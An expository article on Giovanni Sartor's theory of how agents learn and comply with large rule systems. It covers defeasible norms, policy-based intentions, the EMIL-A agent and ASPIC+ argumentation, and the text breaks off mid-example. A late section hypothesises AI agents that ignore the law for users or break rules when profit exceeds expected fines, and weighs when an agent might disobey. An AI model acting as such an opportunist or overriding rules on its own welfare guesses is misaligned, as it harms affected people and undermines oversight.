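# How artificial agents can work out what a large institution's rules require of them

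## Why an agent must look up what an institution requires

A normative system is a set of norms, such as a country's law or a university's regulations, from which one can draw conclusions about duties. Legal theory, logic and artificial intelligence all study how to reason with such systems. The central problem is that people and computer programs routinely commit themselves to rules they have never read and could not remember. In *Intentional Compliance with Normative Systems*, the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor (2012) asked how large systems can direct what people do when no single mind contains all their norms. *Reasoning with Normative Systems* (Sartor, 2015) described how an agent can take the relevant norms and facts as premises, build arguments from them and conclude what is obligatory according to the system.

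In an example from the 2015 chapter, Tom has sold his house at a profit and wonders whether he owes income tax on the gain. He means to obey the law but doesn't know what it requires, so he asks Ann, a tax expert. Ann can't answer from memory either. She remembers that capital gains are taxable and vaguely recalls that there are exceptions. She searches and finds that, under the chapter's simplified tax code, the seller owes nothing on a house that he bought more than five years before the sale and has lived in. Now she knows which facts to ask Tom about. He bought the house more than five years ago but never lived there, so Ann tells him he has to pay.

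*Commitment to comply* (Sartor, 2012), a set of lecture slides, describes a digital agent that enters an electronic marketplace and commits itself to respect all the marketplace's rules. The slides also mention a new professor who signs a contract to follow the university's regulations, and a doctoral student whom the university directs to a booklet. In each case, the agent commits first and only later finds out what the commitment requires, a piece at a time, when a situation calls for it.

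### Why memory does not suffice

A social norm is one that the members of a group share, learn from one another and apply directly, such as waiting one's turn in a queue. According to Sartor, people who endorse such a norm must have it stored in memory. An institutional system is a normative system whose norms come mostly from the deliberate acts of an authority, such as a parliament, a company's management or an airport operator. A bounded agent, meaning a human or artificial agent with limited memory, information and computing time, cannot rely on memorizing the norms of such a system.

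The authority has discretion in setting its rules. The legislator chose five years as the period in the exemption, and the values Tom shares with his neighbours don't determine whether it should be five years, four or eight. Tom could hardly learn the rule by watching other people either, since few people sell houses often and nobody sees their tax returns. The rules also cover specialised situations that most agents have never been in. An agent can't work out such rules from general good sense, so it has to find the text or someone who has read it.

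Another reason is the number of norms, which Sartor puts at up to hundreds of thousands in an institutional system, though he gives no count. Recent figures support his estimate for national law. *Datenbasis Bürokratieindex* (2026), a data sheet that the business school ESMT Berlin published with an analysis by Stefan Wagner, lists 1,323 German federal statutes in force on 1 January 2026. They contain 50,067 sections and 140,824 subsections, and fill 40,270 standard pages. The count excludes ministerial regulations and the laws of the German states and municipalities.

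Regulations make up much of the total, as France shows. In *Inflation normative*, the Assemblée nationale's record of a question to the government of 2 July 2026, the deputy Christophe Naegelen puts the number of articles in force at over 367,000, two thirds of them regulatory. Naegelen was attacking the growth of the rule book and had good reason to pick a large number, but his figure fits the official trend. Bailleux (2025), in *La France championne du monde… pour les textes et les normes*, reported 359,851 "texts" for 25 January 2025. These were almost certainly articles, because the French government's own series, *Indicateurs de suivi de l'activité normative*, counts legislative and regulatory articles on that date each year.

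The number of articles is only a rough guide to the number of norms, since one article may contain half a dozen norms and another only a date of entry into force. The order of magnitude is right for a whole legal system, but too high for some of the other systems Sartor has in mind, such as the regulations of a company or a condominium. The house rules of a block of flats may run to ten pages, and a diligent resident could learn them by heart. She would still have to read them once, because whoever wrote them had discretion over what to require, and she could not have guessed what they chose.

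Rules also change, so a memorised copy goes out of date. According to the figures in *Datenbasis Bürokratieindex*, German federal statutes grew by a net 527 sections and 2,008 subsections between January 2025 and January 2026. These figures understate the turnover, because rewriting an existing section doesn't change the total. Since 2006 the number of sections has risen by a third and the number of pages by 82 per cent, so the average section has grown from about 0.59 to 0.80 of a page. Longer sections could mean more conditions and exceptions per rule, which would fit Sartor's point about specificity, but the page count can't rule out wordier drafting. In France, the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, responded to Naegelen by citing a large simplification decree of February 2026 and announcing two more, for July and the autumn. Someone who had learned the affected rules in January would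 have had three rounds of revision to catch up with by the end of the year.

Even a complete and current text leaves open what its words mean. Lecornu conceded this in the same reply, saying that he wanted interpretation to be more predictable and that the government answers deputies' written questions partly so that officials know how to read a statute. *Law and Logic* (2015), a review by Sartor and the computer scientist Henry Prakken, gives the example of a notice that opens a post to persons with a degree in economics and in law. The grammar leaves unclear whether an applicant needs both degrees or only one.

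The argument from storage was about the human mind, and it is weak for software. Even at 2,000 characters a page, the German federal statutes come to about 80 million characters, which any laptop can hold. Sartor partly anticipates this point, noting that a single repository of all the norms would soon be useless without constant updating, but a machine can download updates. To know what the text requires in the case at hand, an agent that has all of it must still pick out the few norms that bear on its situation, settle what they mean, find their exceptions and match them with the facts. Professionals have trouble with this even with the rule book on their desks. Prakken and Sartor name two major sources of error among officials who process social benefit claims: incomplete knowledge of the relevant regulations, and inability to handle their often complex conditions. Better storage would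 help with the first of these at most.

### From "What ought I to do?" to "What does N require of me?"

Someone who has absorbed a social norm can usually answer the question "What ought I to do?" directly. An agent that faces a large system N must first ask "What does N require of me?" It can answer that question correctly without thinking that N is just, or even that it has any reason to obey N. The slides give the example of a shop-owner who decides, under threat, to follow the rules of a mafia organisation, which include paying protection money every month. She needs to know precisely what those rules require of her, but knowing this doesn't commit her to the view that she ought to pay.

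In Sartor's account, an agent moves from the second question to action through a policy-based intention, which is a standing intention to do whatever the system turns out to require. Tom had such an intention before he met Ann. An agent that means to break rules also needs to know what the system requires. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, defines disobedience as intentional norm violation and counts the justified exception and civil disobedience among its types. On that definition, an agent that breaks a rule it never looked up has not disobeyed, because it did not know about the rule.

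To answer the question about N, the agent first searches the system for norms that might bear on the act it is considering, including norms that make exceptions to other norms. It then establishes the facts that those norms mention. Sartor defines relevant facts as those that support an argument for the obligation or an argument that defeats it, which is why Ann had to ask how long ago Tom had bought the house and whether he had lived in it, but not what colour it was. The agent uses the norms and facts to build arguments for and against the obligation, then checks which of them survive the others. The result is a statement about the system, such as "according to this tax code, Tom must pay". The steps don't have to run strictly in order, since an unexpected answer to one of Ann's questions could have sent her back to the code.

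### The notation

Carrying out the procedure exactly requires a notation for actions, duties and rules. The table lists the symbols with an example of each.

| Symbol or term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E_j φ | agent j brings it about that φ | E_John Damaged(Tom): John damages Tom |
| O | it is obligatory that | O E_John Compensated(Tom): John must compensate Tom |
| P | it is permitted that | P E_John Smoke: John may smoke |
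| A ⇒ B | a norm: if A holds, B follows unless an exception or counterargument intervenes | SellsHouse(x) ⇒ O E_x PayTax |
| deontic norm | a norm whose consequence is an obligation, prohibition or permission | E_x Damaged(y) ⇒ O E_x Compensated(y): whoever damages another must compensate them |
| constitutive norm | a norm that fixes what counts as what | E_x Injured(y) ⇒ E_x Damaged(y): injuring someone counts as damaging them |
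| C | the set of facts | {E_John Injured(Tom)} |
| N | the set of norms | the two norms in the rows on deontic and constitutive norms |

The formula (C, N) |~ φ means that C and N together support an argument for φ that is justified, meaning it holds up against opposing arguments. With the table's C and N, John's injuring Tom counts as damaging Tom under the constitutive norm, and the deontic norm then requires John to compensate him. So (C, N) |~ O E_John Compensated(Tom).

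The position of the negation sign changes a formula's meaning. ¬E_John Damaged(Tom) means that John does not damage Tom, which is true even if John stays at home. E_John ¬Damaged(Tom) means that John brings it about that Tom is undamaged, for example by pulling him out of the road. A prohibition uses the first form, so O ¬E_John Damaged(Tom) forbids John to damage Tom but does not require him to protect Tom. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so P E_John Smoke abbreviates ¬O ¬E_John Smoke. In standard deontic logic, the usual textbook logic of obligation, whatever is obligatory is also permitted (Oφ → Pφ, where → is the strict conditional, which has no exceptions). Oφ → φ is not a law of that logic, because people violate their obligations. E_j φ → φ, however, always holds, because nobody has brought about something that is not the case.

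C contains the relevant facts that N does not itself establish, so its contents depend on N. For example, if a traffic code defines which driving counts as negligent, the agent must derive whether a driver was negligent, and C should contain the plainer facts that the definition mentions, such as the driver's speed.

Besides duties and definitions, real systems contain norms that grant powers. Prakken and Sartor give the example of smoking in schools. One norm prohibits smoking on school premises, and another defines what counts as school premises. A statute may empower the city council to regulate smoking, another law may give justices of the peace authority to decide disputes, and a regulation may authorise police officers to issue fines. A visitor who wants to know whether she may smoke in the car park needs the prohibition and the definition. She needs the statute on the council's powers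 only if she doubts that the prohibition is valid.

### Why a strict "if" fails

An exemption cannot override a general rule if both are written as ordinary strict conditionals in classical logic, even though writing every norm that way would be simpler. Let A stand for "x sells a house at a profit", B for "x must pay income tax on the gain", and X for "x bought the house more than five years ago and has lived in it". Suppose the code's main rule is A → B, and sellers who meet X are exempt. In classical logic, A → B entails (A ∧ X) → B whatever X is. Adding a condition to the "if" side can never remove the conclusion, so the exemption has no effect. If the exemption is written as a second strict rule, (A ∧ X) → ¬B, then a seller who meets both conditions both must and need not pay, and classical logic derives every statement from that contradiction.

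The obvious repair is to build the exemption into the rule: (A ∧ ¬X) → B. This works passably with one exemption. But legislators cannot foresee all the circumstances in which people will apply a law, so, as Prakken and Sartor point out, they write in general terms and add open-ended exceptions such as self-defence or *force majeure* (events beyond anyone's control). Nobody can list in advance every case that the rule would have to exclude. The agent also cannot apply the repaired rule until it has proved ¬X. If Ann had been unable to reach Tom, she could not have said, even provisionally, that he owed the tax. And the agent would have to rewrite the rule each time the legislator enacted another exemption, perhaps in a different statute, even though the rule's official text had stayed the same.

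The defeasible conditional A ⇒ B avoids all this. It supports B by default, but the agent can withdraw that conclusion when it learns more. Given only A, the agent concludes B. If it is also given X and a norm that makes X an exception, it no longer concludes B, because the argument from the exception defeats the argument for the tax. The original rule stays as the legislator wrote it.

The law limits this default. An official may assume that no exceptional circumstance exists until someone shows that one does, but for some facts the law requires proof either way. Prakken and Sartor give marital status as an example. If benefit rules treat married and unmarried people differently, an official can't assume a claimant is unmarried just because the file has no marriage certificate.

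### The system and the part of it that an agent has

Sartor writes what Ann found as L ⊇ {…}, meaning that the law L includes her two norms. Those two norms are her norm base, the norms of the system that she has represented, and they are a tiny fragment of L. The same goes for the marketplace agent, whose norm base may be a file of rules that its programmer copied last spring, before the operator changed the rules.

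If legal rules were strict conditionals, knowing only part of the law would be fairly harmless. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that extra premises never remove a conclusion. Whatever followed from a correct fragment of the law would also follow from the whole law, so an agent with only a fragment could at worst miss some of its duties. Defeasible norms can have exceptions, so a conclusion drawn from a fragment may not follow from the whole law. Suppose Ann had stopped after the first rule. She would have given the right answer for Tom by luck, but she would have told a client who had lived in his house for ten years that he owed a tax from which the law exempts him, even though the rule was genuine and she had applied it correctly. An agent that acts on a fragment therefore needs some sense of what the fragment may be missing, and Ann had one only because she vaguely remembered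 that there were exceptions.

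## Social norms and institutional systems compared

Tom intends to pay whatever tax he owes, but he does not know what he owes until Ann answers him. His case poses a difficulty for a theory that the cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi developed from the 1990s on. They held that a norm guides behaviour by entering people's minds and giving them new goals. Sartor calls theories of this kind mentalistic.

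### How a norm becomes a goal

A duty is usually not something its bearer already wanted to do. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, therefore asks how an agent guided by its own goals can take on a goal from outside. He calls this goal-adoption, in which X comes to have the goal p because she believes that Y has it. The motive can be self-interest, as when Adam Smith's butcher adopts his customer's goal of having dinner in order to earn money. In a stronger form, adhesion, Y also wants X to adopt the goal, and X adopts it partly for that reason, as when she grants a request or carries out an order.

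Obeying a norm is a kind of adhesion. The norm addresses a whole class, such as drivers or people who sell houses, so an agent has to recognise that it belongs to that class. Ideally, the agent then obeys because it recognises the authority behind the norm, and obeying from fear of a penalty is second best. Castelfranchi illustrates the importance of the reason with a pregnant woman on a bus who believes she has a right to a seat. If a passenger gets up because he has reached his stop, or because she has offered him two dollars, she gets the seat but he hasn't acknowledged her right. By the same reasoning, an agent that has never had a norm in mind can comply with it by accident but can't obey it.

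### EMIL-A, from first hint to habit

EMIL-A is a software agent built on this theory to simulate how norms arise and spread in a population. *Cognitive dynamics of norm compliance. From norm adoption to flexible automated conformity* (Andrighetto and Conte, 2012) describes three of its modules, one that forms beliefs about norms, one that adopts a norm as a goal, and one that complies with it. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) illustrates the first module with the norm that one must answer when asked.

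The agent records each thing it sees or hears as four items: who did or said it, the action concerned, the type of input, and who observed it. If someone tells it "You must answer when asked", or that it is impolite not to answer, it forms a candidate belief that one must answer when asked and holds it in working memory. Seeing Paul answer a question isn't enough to form the candidate, but once the candidate exists, Paul's answer counts as evidence for it. When the share of people the agent has seen complying passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a full normative belief and moves to the "normative board", a long-term memory that ranks norms by salience, or how active each norm is in the group at the time. The agent drops a candidate if no more evidence arrives within a fixed period.

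*Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) distinguishes three beliefs an agent can hold about a norm: that it exists, that it applies to the agent, and that violators get punished. The agent can't comply without the first two beliefs, while the third only adds pressure to comply.

The agent acts on a belief only after the adoption module turns it into a normative goal. The agent keeps that goal only as long as it keeps the belief, much as someone who wants to go to the beach because she expects sun loses interest when the forecast changes. According to Cecconi and colleagues, the agent adopts the goal if it expects this to serve a goal it already has, such as avoiding punishment. The compliance module then compares the new goal with the agent's other goals and acts on it, unless it is already met or conflicts with something more important. If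 there is a conflict, the agent postpones the new goal, just as someone who hears a question while pulling a child out of the road will answer it later.

Weighing costs and benefits every time is wasteful if the answer never changes. Andrighetto and colleagues therefore built an extended version, EMIL-I-A, that can form habits. Once the norm's salience and the number of times the agent has done the calculation have each passed a threshold, the agent complies without calculating. It still updates the norm's salience, which rises when the agent itself cooperates and falls when it sees violators go unpunished. If salience falls far enough, the agent goes back to calculating.

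They tested the design on populations of 100 agents that repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some agents could form the habit of cooperating, while "strategic" agents repeated whichever action had worked best so far. In one version, agents could punish defectors only during the first 600 rounds. Cooperation continued after the cut-off in populations with many habit-formers but not in those with few. This is decent evidence that the mechanism works as intended in a simulation. But the experiment involved a single norm, which the habit-formers held from the start, so it is little evidence of how agents would handle a hundred thousand unfamiliar norms.

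Cecconi and colleagues nevertheless extend the approach to law. They argue that laws and social norms differ in origin, transmission and enforcement, but that an agent needs the same mental equipment to represent, reason about and decide on either. This is plausible for adoption and compliance, but the recognition step they describe would miss much of the law. A statute that came into force this morning has no record of compliance, and people fill in their tax returns in private, so the agent would see too little compliance for the candidate belief to reach the threshold before it expired. A designer could fix this by letting texts from an official source skip the threshold, and Castelfranchi says that an authority's first job is to proclaim a norm so that people recognise it as one. Even then, the agent would have to take in the norms one by one, and it would have no motive to follow those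 it hadn't reached yet.

### One motive for the whole system

Sartor based his challenge on this gap. If every motive to comply had to start from a belief about a particular norm, a system too large for any one person to know could direct very little of what people do, and Tom would have no motive concerning capital gains. Yet he takes the trouble to ask Ann, and he is ready to pay if she tells him to.

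Castelfranchi does allow for a good deal of ignorance. A child brushes his teeth because his mother wants him to, without understanding tooth decay, and citizens often follow their government's rules in the same way. But the child lacks only the reason for the rule, whereas Tom doesn't know what he has to do. An account that doesn't rely on beliefs and goals wouldn't help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, researchers are free to explain norm-following by mental mechanisms that look little like beliefs or desires. That might change the account of how people store the rule about queuing, but Tom hasn't stored the tax rule in any form.

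Sartor's solution is a single stored motive that covers the whole system. In his slides, Sartor writes this policy-based intention, with small changes of notation, as

Int_j(A | O_N A)

Int_j means that agent j intends something, the bar means "on condition that", and O_N A means that A is obligatory according to system N, given the actual facts. Here j and N are a particular agent and system, while A ranges over any act or omission, including acts j has never thought of. This one attitude can therefore cover a rule book of any size.

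A specific intention follows from the policy in a few steps. For example, John has injured Tom, so he owes Tom compensation under N.

1. Int_John(A | O_N A). This is John's policy.
2. Int_John(E_John Compensated(Tom) | O_N E_John Compensated(Tom)). This is line 1 with "John compensates Tom" put in for A.
3. O_N E_John Compensated(Tom). This follows from the injury and N's norms on damage.
4. Int_John(E_John Compensated(Tom)). The condition in line 2 holds by line 3, so John intends to compensate Tom.

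John must have found out what line 3 states. An obligation he doesn't know about gives him no intention, and a mistake about N can give him an intention to do something N doesn't require. According to the abstract of Sartor's working paper, the policy supplies a motive for an act once the agent has established that the act is obligatory.

Sartor's proposal keeps most of the mentalistic theory. John still moves from a belief to an intention, but his motive comes first and his belief about what N requires comes later, perhaps years later. Sartor published the revised paper in a volume of essays in honour of Castelfranchi, and the proposal is better seen as an amendment to Castelfranchi's theory than as a refutation of it.

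### Why adopt the policy?

An agent needs a motive to adopt the policy. Sartor lists self-interest, altruism and the common good, which concern consequences. He also lists reciprocity and a sense of duty, which he classes as deontological, meaning that they concern what one owes. The shop-owner who obeys the mafia acts from self-interest. A judge who swears to respect the constitution may act from duty. An altruist may adopt the policy because she thinks that N reliably tracks moral reasons, so that an obligation under N is evidence that the act does good. She can then rely on N without working out the good in each case, but only if N, unlike the mafia's rules, deserves that trust.

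Reciprocity makes the policy depend on what other people do. Sartor describes compliance as a coordination game in which complying becomes more useful as more people comply, but is worthwhile only once their number passes a threshold. Under a rule against leaving bicycles in a stairwell, for example, one resident's compliance achieves nothing if ten others still leave their bicycles there. For Sartor, whether people actually comply as members of a complying group is an empirical question.

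Castelfranchi holds that a norm aims to be obeyed out of respect for authority, and that obedience from any other motive falls short. Sartor's formula is the same whatever the motive for obeying. His approach seems right for institutions, at least as a description of how they get results. For example, the tax office wants Tom's money and cannot check whether he paid out of duty or fear.

An indifferent agent lacks the policy. She satisfies ¬Int_j(A | O_N A), which means that the fact that N requires something doesn't lead her to intend it. She may still do it for other reasons, like a non-smoker who complies with a smoking ban. Moving the negation inside the brackets gives Int_j(¬A | O_N A), which describes what Sartor calls a diabolic agent, one that intends the opposite of whatever N requires.

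The opportunist is more interesting, because he has the policy and makes exceptions to it when compliance would cost him something. If w_j(A) is j's own welfare when he does A, then his exception is

¬Int_j(A | O_N A ∧ w_j(A) < w_j(¬A))

If the bar worked like a strict conditional, an intention to do A whenever O_N A holds would also apply when A is burdensome, so nobody could have both the policy and an exception for those cases. The policy must therefore be defeasible, like the norms it refers to.

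A policy of complying also makes no practical difference to an opportunist who makes every exception of this kind. He complies only when complying is at least as good for him as not complying, and apart from ties, he would have done A in those cases anyway. The policy makes a difference only to someone who sometimes complies when it is worse for him, or who doesn't compare the options each time. Sartor suggests that having the policy may be more useful than not having it. One likely reason is that it saves effort, which is also why EMIL-I-A forms habits. But EMIL-I-A has to go through the same calculation many times before it can stop, while a policy-based intention covers a norm the first time the agent meets it.

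### Habits, experts and exceptions

Traffic law seems to be an exception to this contrast. Authorities enact it, and it has many more rules than queuing does, yet drivers remember its main rules and stop at a red light without thinking. Castelfranchi treats this as a shortcut. The driver once reasoned from the norm to the action, and now the red light triggers the action directly. He contrasts this with paying taxes or a fine, which takes conscious thought. How often the agent meets each rule and how fast it must react explain the difference better than the rules' origin, which is the state in both cases. Andrighetto and colleagues likewise expect people to internalise norms that they often need in a hurry.

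Sartor can accept all this, since he claims only that agents can't store most of the norms in a large system. The example shows that "social" and "institutional" are a rough guide to which norms an agent will have in memory. It also shows a risk of storing institutional norms. EMIL-I-A detects that a norm is fading by seeing people break it without punishment. If a legislature repealed a traffic rule overnight and other drivers kept to it out of habit, EMIL-I-A would have no reason to stop complying, whereas a driver with Sartor's policy would have one as soon as she learned of the repeal, because N would no longer require anything of her.

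A tax adviser who knows the code by heart doesn't have to look anything up, so the argument from memory doesn't apply to her. But she still needs a client's facts to work out what the code requires of that client. Most of what she remembers doesn't apply to her own affairs, and she can know it perfectly without caring whether anyone complies. In EMIL-A's terms, she believes that the norm exists but doesn't believe that it applies to her, and she has no normative goal. Castelfranchi makes a similar point about legislators and inspectors, who think of a norm as something for other people to follow. So even in humans, remembering a norm is separate from being motivated by it, and Sartor's account depends more on that separation than on people having poor memories.

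Social norms have exceptions, as institutional rules do. People in a queue let someone with a bleeding hand go first, and hardly anyone thinks this breaks the rule. The two kinds of norm differ in how an agent finds out about an exception. A member of the group can usually work out this exception from what queues are for, and she can see from the others' faces if she got it wrong. Tom can't work out the exceptions to the five-year rule this way. Someone who sold after four years and eleven months might feel that he falls within the spirit of the exemption, but he would still owe the tax.

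### A machine with every statute in memory

Sartor's argument from memory does not apply to a computer that stores every statute. The legislator's discretion and the specialised subject matter were reasons for needing the text, so having it deals with them too. Updates are easy if the statutes are in a file, but harder for a language model that learned them in training, because its memory dates from then. Ambiguous wording is as much of a problem as before.

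The distinction between having a norm and being motivated to follow it applies fully to institutional systems. A server can store the complete law of France without having any goal of obeying it. If a designer tried to supply the motive as EMIL-A does, by having the agent adopt a goal for each stored norm that applies to it, the agent would first have to check hundreds of thousands of norms for relevance, and most of them would apply to pharmacists, employers or shipowners. This approach would also cause trouble when the agent needs to know a system that it shouldn't follow. A program that answers questions about Islamic law has to know that this law forbids receiving interest on loans, but a bank that uses the program to answer customers' questions wouldn't want it to adopt the goal of refusing interest. With Int_j(A | O_N A), the designer chooses N once, and the agent treats every other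 stored rule book only as information.

Some designers would skip intentions and build the norms in as constraints, so that a trading agent simply can't bid above the market's limit. Castelfranchi would reply that this agent conforms without obeying, because in his view a norm presupposes that its addressee could break it. The operator of the marketplace may not care about the difference, and has little reason to if the limit is simple and never changes. The difference matters when the rule has an exception that the designer didn't build in, or when the operator changes the limit overnight. An agent that checks what N requires can cope with both, although it may check badly or fail to check at all.

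### Should an artificial agent follow the law?

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that, in high-stakes settings such as government, designers should build AI agents that refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for tell them to. These agents would follow a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In Sartor's notation, N is then a selected part of the law. The motive for the policy belongs to the designer or the regulator, so the agent doesn't need a sense of duty.

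The other types of agent also have machine versions. An agent that does whatever its user asks, without regard to the law, is the indifferent agent. An agent that breaks a rule whenever the user's expected profit exceeds the expected fine is an opportunist that serves the user's welfare instead of its own. The opportunist is more tempting commercially because it will look law-abiding wherever enforcement is good.

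The main objection to a general policy of compliance is that the formula places no limit on what N may contain. Sartor's examples of commitment include Adolf Eichmann's oath of obedience on entering the SS. An artificial agent with the policy Int_j(A | O_N A) would carry out the worst laws of whatever state N belongs to. A narrower policy that covers only prohibitions, Int_j(¬A | O_N ¬A), avoids part of this problem because it doesn't commit the agent to doing everything the law commands. But it would still stop the agent from hiding a fugitive where the law forbids it, however unjust the law.

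So there must be room for some disobedience, and the hard part is deciding when. Castelfranchi returns to the driver at the red light, but now an ambulance is behind her with its siren on. The siren interrupts her habit, she remembers that crossing on red is forbidden, and she may conclude that it is better to cross. Whether this is disobedience depends on the traffic code. If the code lets drivers cross to make way for an ambulance, N doesn't require her to stay, and her policy gives her no intention to stay. If it doesn't, she breaks the rule on purpose, which fits the definition of disobedience that Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues use. An artificial agent should therefore search the code for an exception before it considers breaking the rule, since there may be no conflict.

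If the search finds nothing, the agent needs a test for when to break the rule. One candidate is the test used by the altruist who makes exceptions in Sartor's slides, who breaks a rule when compliance would leave people worse off overall. This test has the same form as the opportunist's exception, with the sum of everyone's welfare in place of w_j. The driver can apply it fairly well because she sees the ambulance and the empty junction. A trading agent that tried to estimate the welfare of everyone in a market would mostly be guessing, and each wrong guess could lead it to break a rule without benefiting anyone. There is a good case for such an agent refusing to act and referring the matter to a person, at least where the law permits it to do nothing and waiting does little harm.

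## Combining norms and facts through arguments

John intended to compensate Tom only once he had established that N required it, and this requirement was a premise in the derivation of his intention. An agent derives such a premise by building arguments from the norms and facts it has.

Sartor took the method, with simplifications, from ASPIC+, which grew out of a European research project of 2004 to 2007 and was later generalised by Prakken and the computer scientist Sanjay Modgil. According to the tutorial *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying systems, not a system itself. To specify a system, as Sartor did, users choose a language, a set of inference rules and, if they want one, an order of strength among arguments.

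### How to build an argument

An argumentation system consists of a logical language, strict inference rules and defeasible inference rules. Sartor's language contains facts, duties and norms, as well as statements of the form A ⇏ B, which mean that A doesn't support B, so the norm A ⇒ B doesn't apply. A strict rule, written ↦, guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, while a defeasible rule, written ⇝, creates only a presumption that its conclusion is true.

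| Rule | Form | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict modus ponens | [φ, φ → ψ] ↦ ψ | applies a conditional that has no exceptions |
| Specification | [φ(x)] ↦ φ(t) | goes from a general formula to a particular case, such as from any seller to Tom |
| Logical axioms | [ ] ↦ φ, if φ is a theorem | brings in any theorem of propositional, action or deontic logic |
| Defeasible modus ponens | [φ, φ ⇒ ψ] ⇝ ψ | applies a norm to a fact |
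| Undercutting | [φ ⇏ ψ] ⇝ ¬r | blocks r, the step from φ and φ ⇒ ψ to ψ |

The name r works as a formula. Asserting r means that the agent may take the step, and asserting ¬r means that it may not. (Sartor's chapter prints the arrow ⇒ in strict modus ponens as well. That must be a slip, since every norm would then hold without exception.)

No rule lets the agent conclude that a norm's condition is false because its conclusion is false. The tutorial uses an example to show why this is sensible. Men usually have no beard, but it would be absurd to conclude that people with beards are usually not men. Likewise, a seller who owes no tax because he is exempt has still sold a house.

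The agent applies these rules to a knowledge base K = (C, N), the facts and norms that it has represented. Each fact or norm counts as a small argument for itself, and the agent makes larger arguments by applying a rule to the conclusions of smaller ones. John's duty to Tom takes seven lines:

1. E_John Injured(Tom). This is a fact in C.
2. E_x Injured(y) ⇒ E_x Damaged(y). This is a norm in N.
3. E_John Injured(Tom) ⇒ E_John Damaged(Tom). From 2 by specification.
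4. E_John Damaged(Tom). From 1 and 3 by defeasible modus ponens.
5. E_x Damaged(y) ⇒ O E_x Compensated(y). This is a norm in N.
6. E_John Damaged(Tom) ⇒ O E_John Compensated(Tom). From 5 by specification.
7. O E_John Compensated(Tom). From 4 and 6 by defeasible modus ponens.

Lines 1 to 4 form a subargument of the whole argument. If N had an exception for injuries in boxing matches and John had injured Tom in one, the exception would block line 4, so the duty in line 7 would no longer follow.

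### How to attack an argument

*Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, opens with a dispute over a bicycle that someone stole from Mary and sold. The buyer claims to own the bicycle because he bought it, but Mary argues that it is hers because she was its original owner. Her argument is a rebuttal, an argument for the opposite conclusion.

Mary's side also objects that he didn't buy the bicycle in good faith. This objection is an undercutter, because it attacks the link between buying something and owning it but doesn't by itself establish who the owner is. As evidence, her side says that he paid only €20. He replies that he paid €25, which attacks a premise. ASPIC+ calls this undermining. (Mary's side concedes the point but maintains that €25 is suspicious too.) Sartor assumes that C contains only truths, so his model has no undermining. An agent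 that uses the model must settle any dispute about the facts beforehand.

Nobody can attack a strict step or its conclusion directly. If the conclusion is false, something it was derived from must also be false, so an opponent has to attack that instead.

A successful attack is called a defeat. An undercutter always succeeds, while a rebuttal fails only if the attacking argument is weaker than its target. Sartor's model leaves out differences in strength, so two arguments that reach opposite conclusions by defeasible steps defeat each other.

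### Finding the justified arguments

For Sartor, an argument is justified if further justified arguments defeat all its defeaters. Since the word "justified" appears in its own definition, this doesn't always fix the answer. If two arguments defeat each other and nothing else is going on, one can call either of them justified, or neither, without breaking the definition. Grounded semantics, which comes from Phan Minh Dung's theory of argumentation of 1995, removes the choice. It starts with no justified arguments and adds only those that have earned their place:

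1. List the arguments and note which defeats which.
2. Mark an argument as justified if it has no defeaters or if all its defeaters are already marked as overruled.
3. Mark an argument as overruled if a justified argument defeats it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes anything. Arguments without a mark are undecided.

The procedure must stop if there are finitely many arguments, because each round except the last marks at least one more argument. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018) build their justified arguments in the same way in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*. They start from the empty set J₀, and each set Jᵢ₊₁ contains the arguments that Jᵢ can defend against every attack.

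Other semantics are less cautious. Preferred semantics, for example, selects the largest sets of arguments that do not conflict with each other and together counter every attack on them. A stand-off between two arguments gives two such sets. A conclusion that appears in only one of them is "credulously" justified, which roughly means that someone could reasonably argue for it. Such conclusions are useful to an advocate preparing a case, but the cautious answer is better for an agent that has to tell its user what the rules require, provided that the agent also reports the stand-off.

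### Sartor's abstract example

Sartor illustrates the method with the facts {a, c, d} and the norms {a ⇒ b, c ⇒ ¬b, d ⇒ (c ⇏ ¬b)}. In the table, r is the name of the step from A4 and A5 to A6. (Sartor's own list uses the label A6 for two different arguments.)

| Argument | Conclusion | Origin | Status with d | Status without d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | a | fact | justified | justified |
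| A2 | a ⇒ b | norm | justified | justified |
| A3 | b | A1, A2 | justified | undecided |
| A4 | c | fact | justified | justified |
| A5 | c ⇒ ¬b | norm | justified | justified |
| A6 | ¬b | A4, A5 | overruled | undecided |
| A7 | d | fact | justified | absent |
| A8 | d ⇒ (c ⇏ ¬b) | norm | justified | justified |
| A9 | c ⇏ ¬b | A7, A8 | justified | absent |
| A10 | ¬r | A9 | justified | absent |

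A3 and A6 rebut each other, and A10 undercuts A6. In the first round, every argument except A3 and A6 is justified because it has no defeaters. A6 is overruled because A10, which defeats it, is justified. In the second round, A3 is justified because its only defeater, A6, has been overruled. So (C, N) |~ b.

Without d, the agent can't build A9 or A10. A3 and A6 still defeat each other, and nothing breaks the tie. The second round changes nothing, so neither b nor ¬b is justified.

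An agent that learned the facts one at a time would conclude b on learning a, withdraw it on learning c, and conclude it again on learning d. Logicians call this last step reinstatement. The agent needs it whenever one norm blocks a conclusion and a second norm limits the first.

### The tax on the house sale

The two norms that Ann found, with shorter names for the conditions, are:

n1: SellsHouse(x) ⇒ O E_x PayTax

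n2: BoughtEarly(x) ∧ LivedIn(x) ⇒ (SellsHouse(x) ⇏ O E_x PayTax)

BoughtEarly(x) means that x bought the house more than five years before the sale. The exemption n2 doesn't assert that anyone is free of the tax. It asserts that, under its conditions, selling a house fails to support the duty. The argument about Tom is short:

1. SellsHouse(Tom). This is a fact.
2. SellsHouse(Tom) ⇒ O E_Tom PayTax. From n1 by specification.
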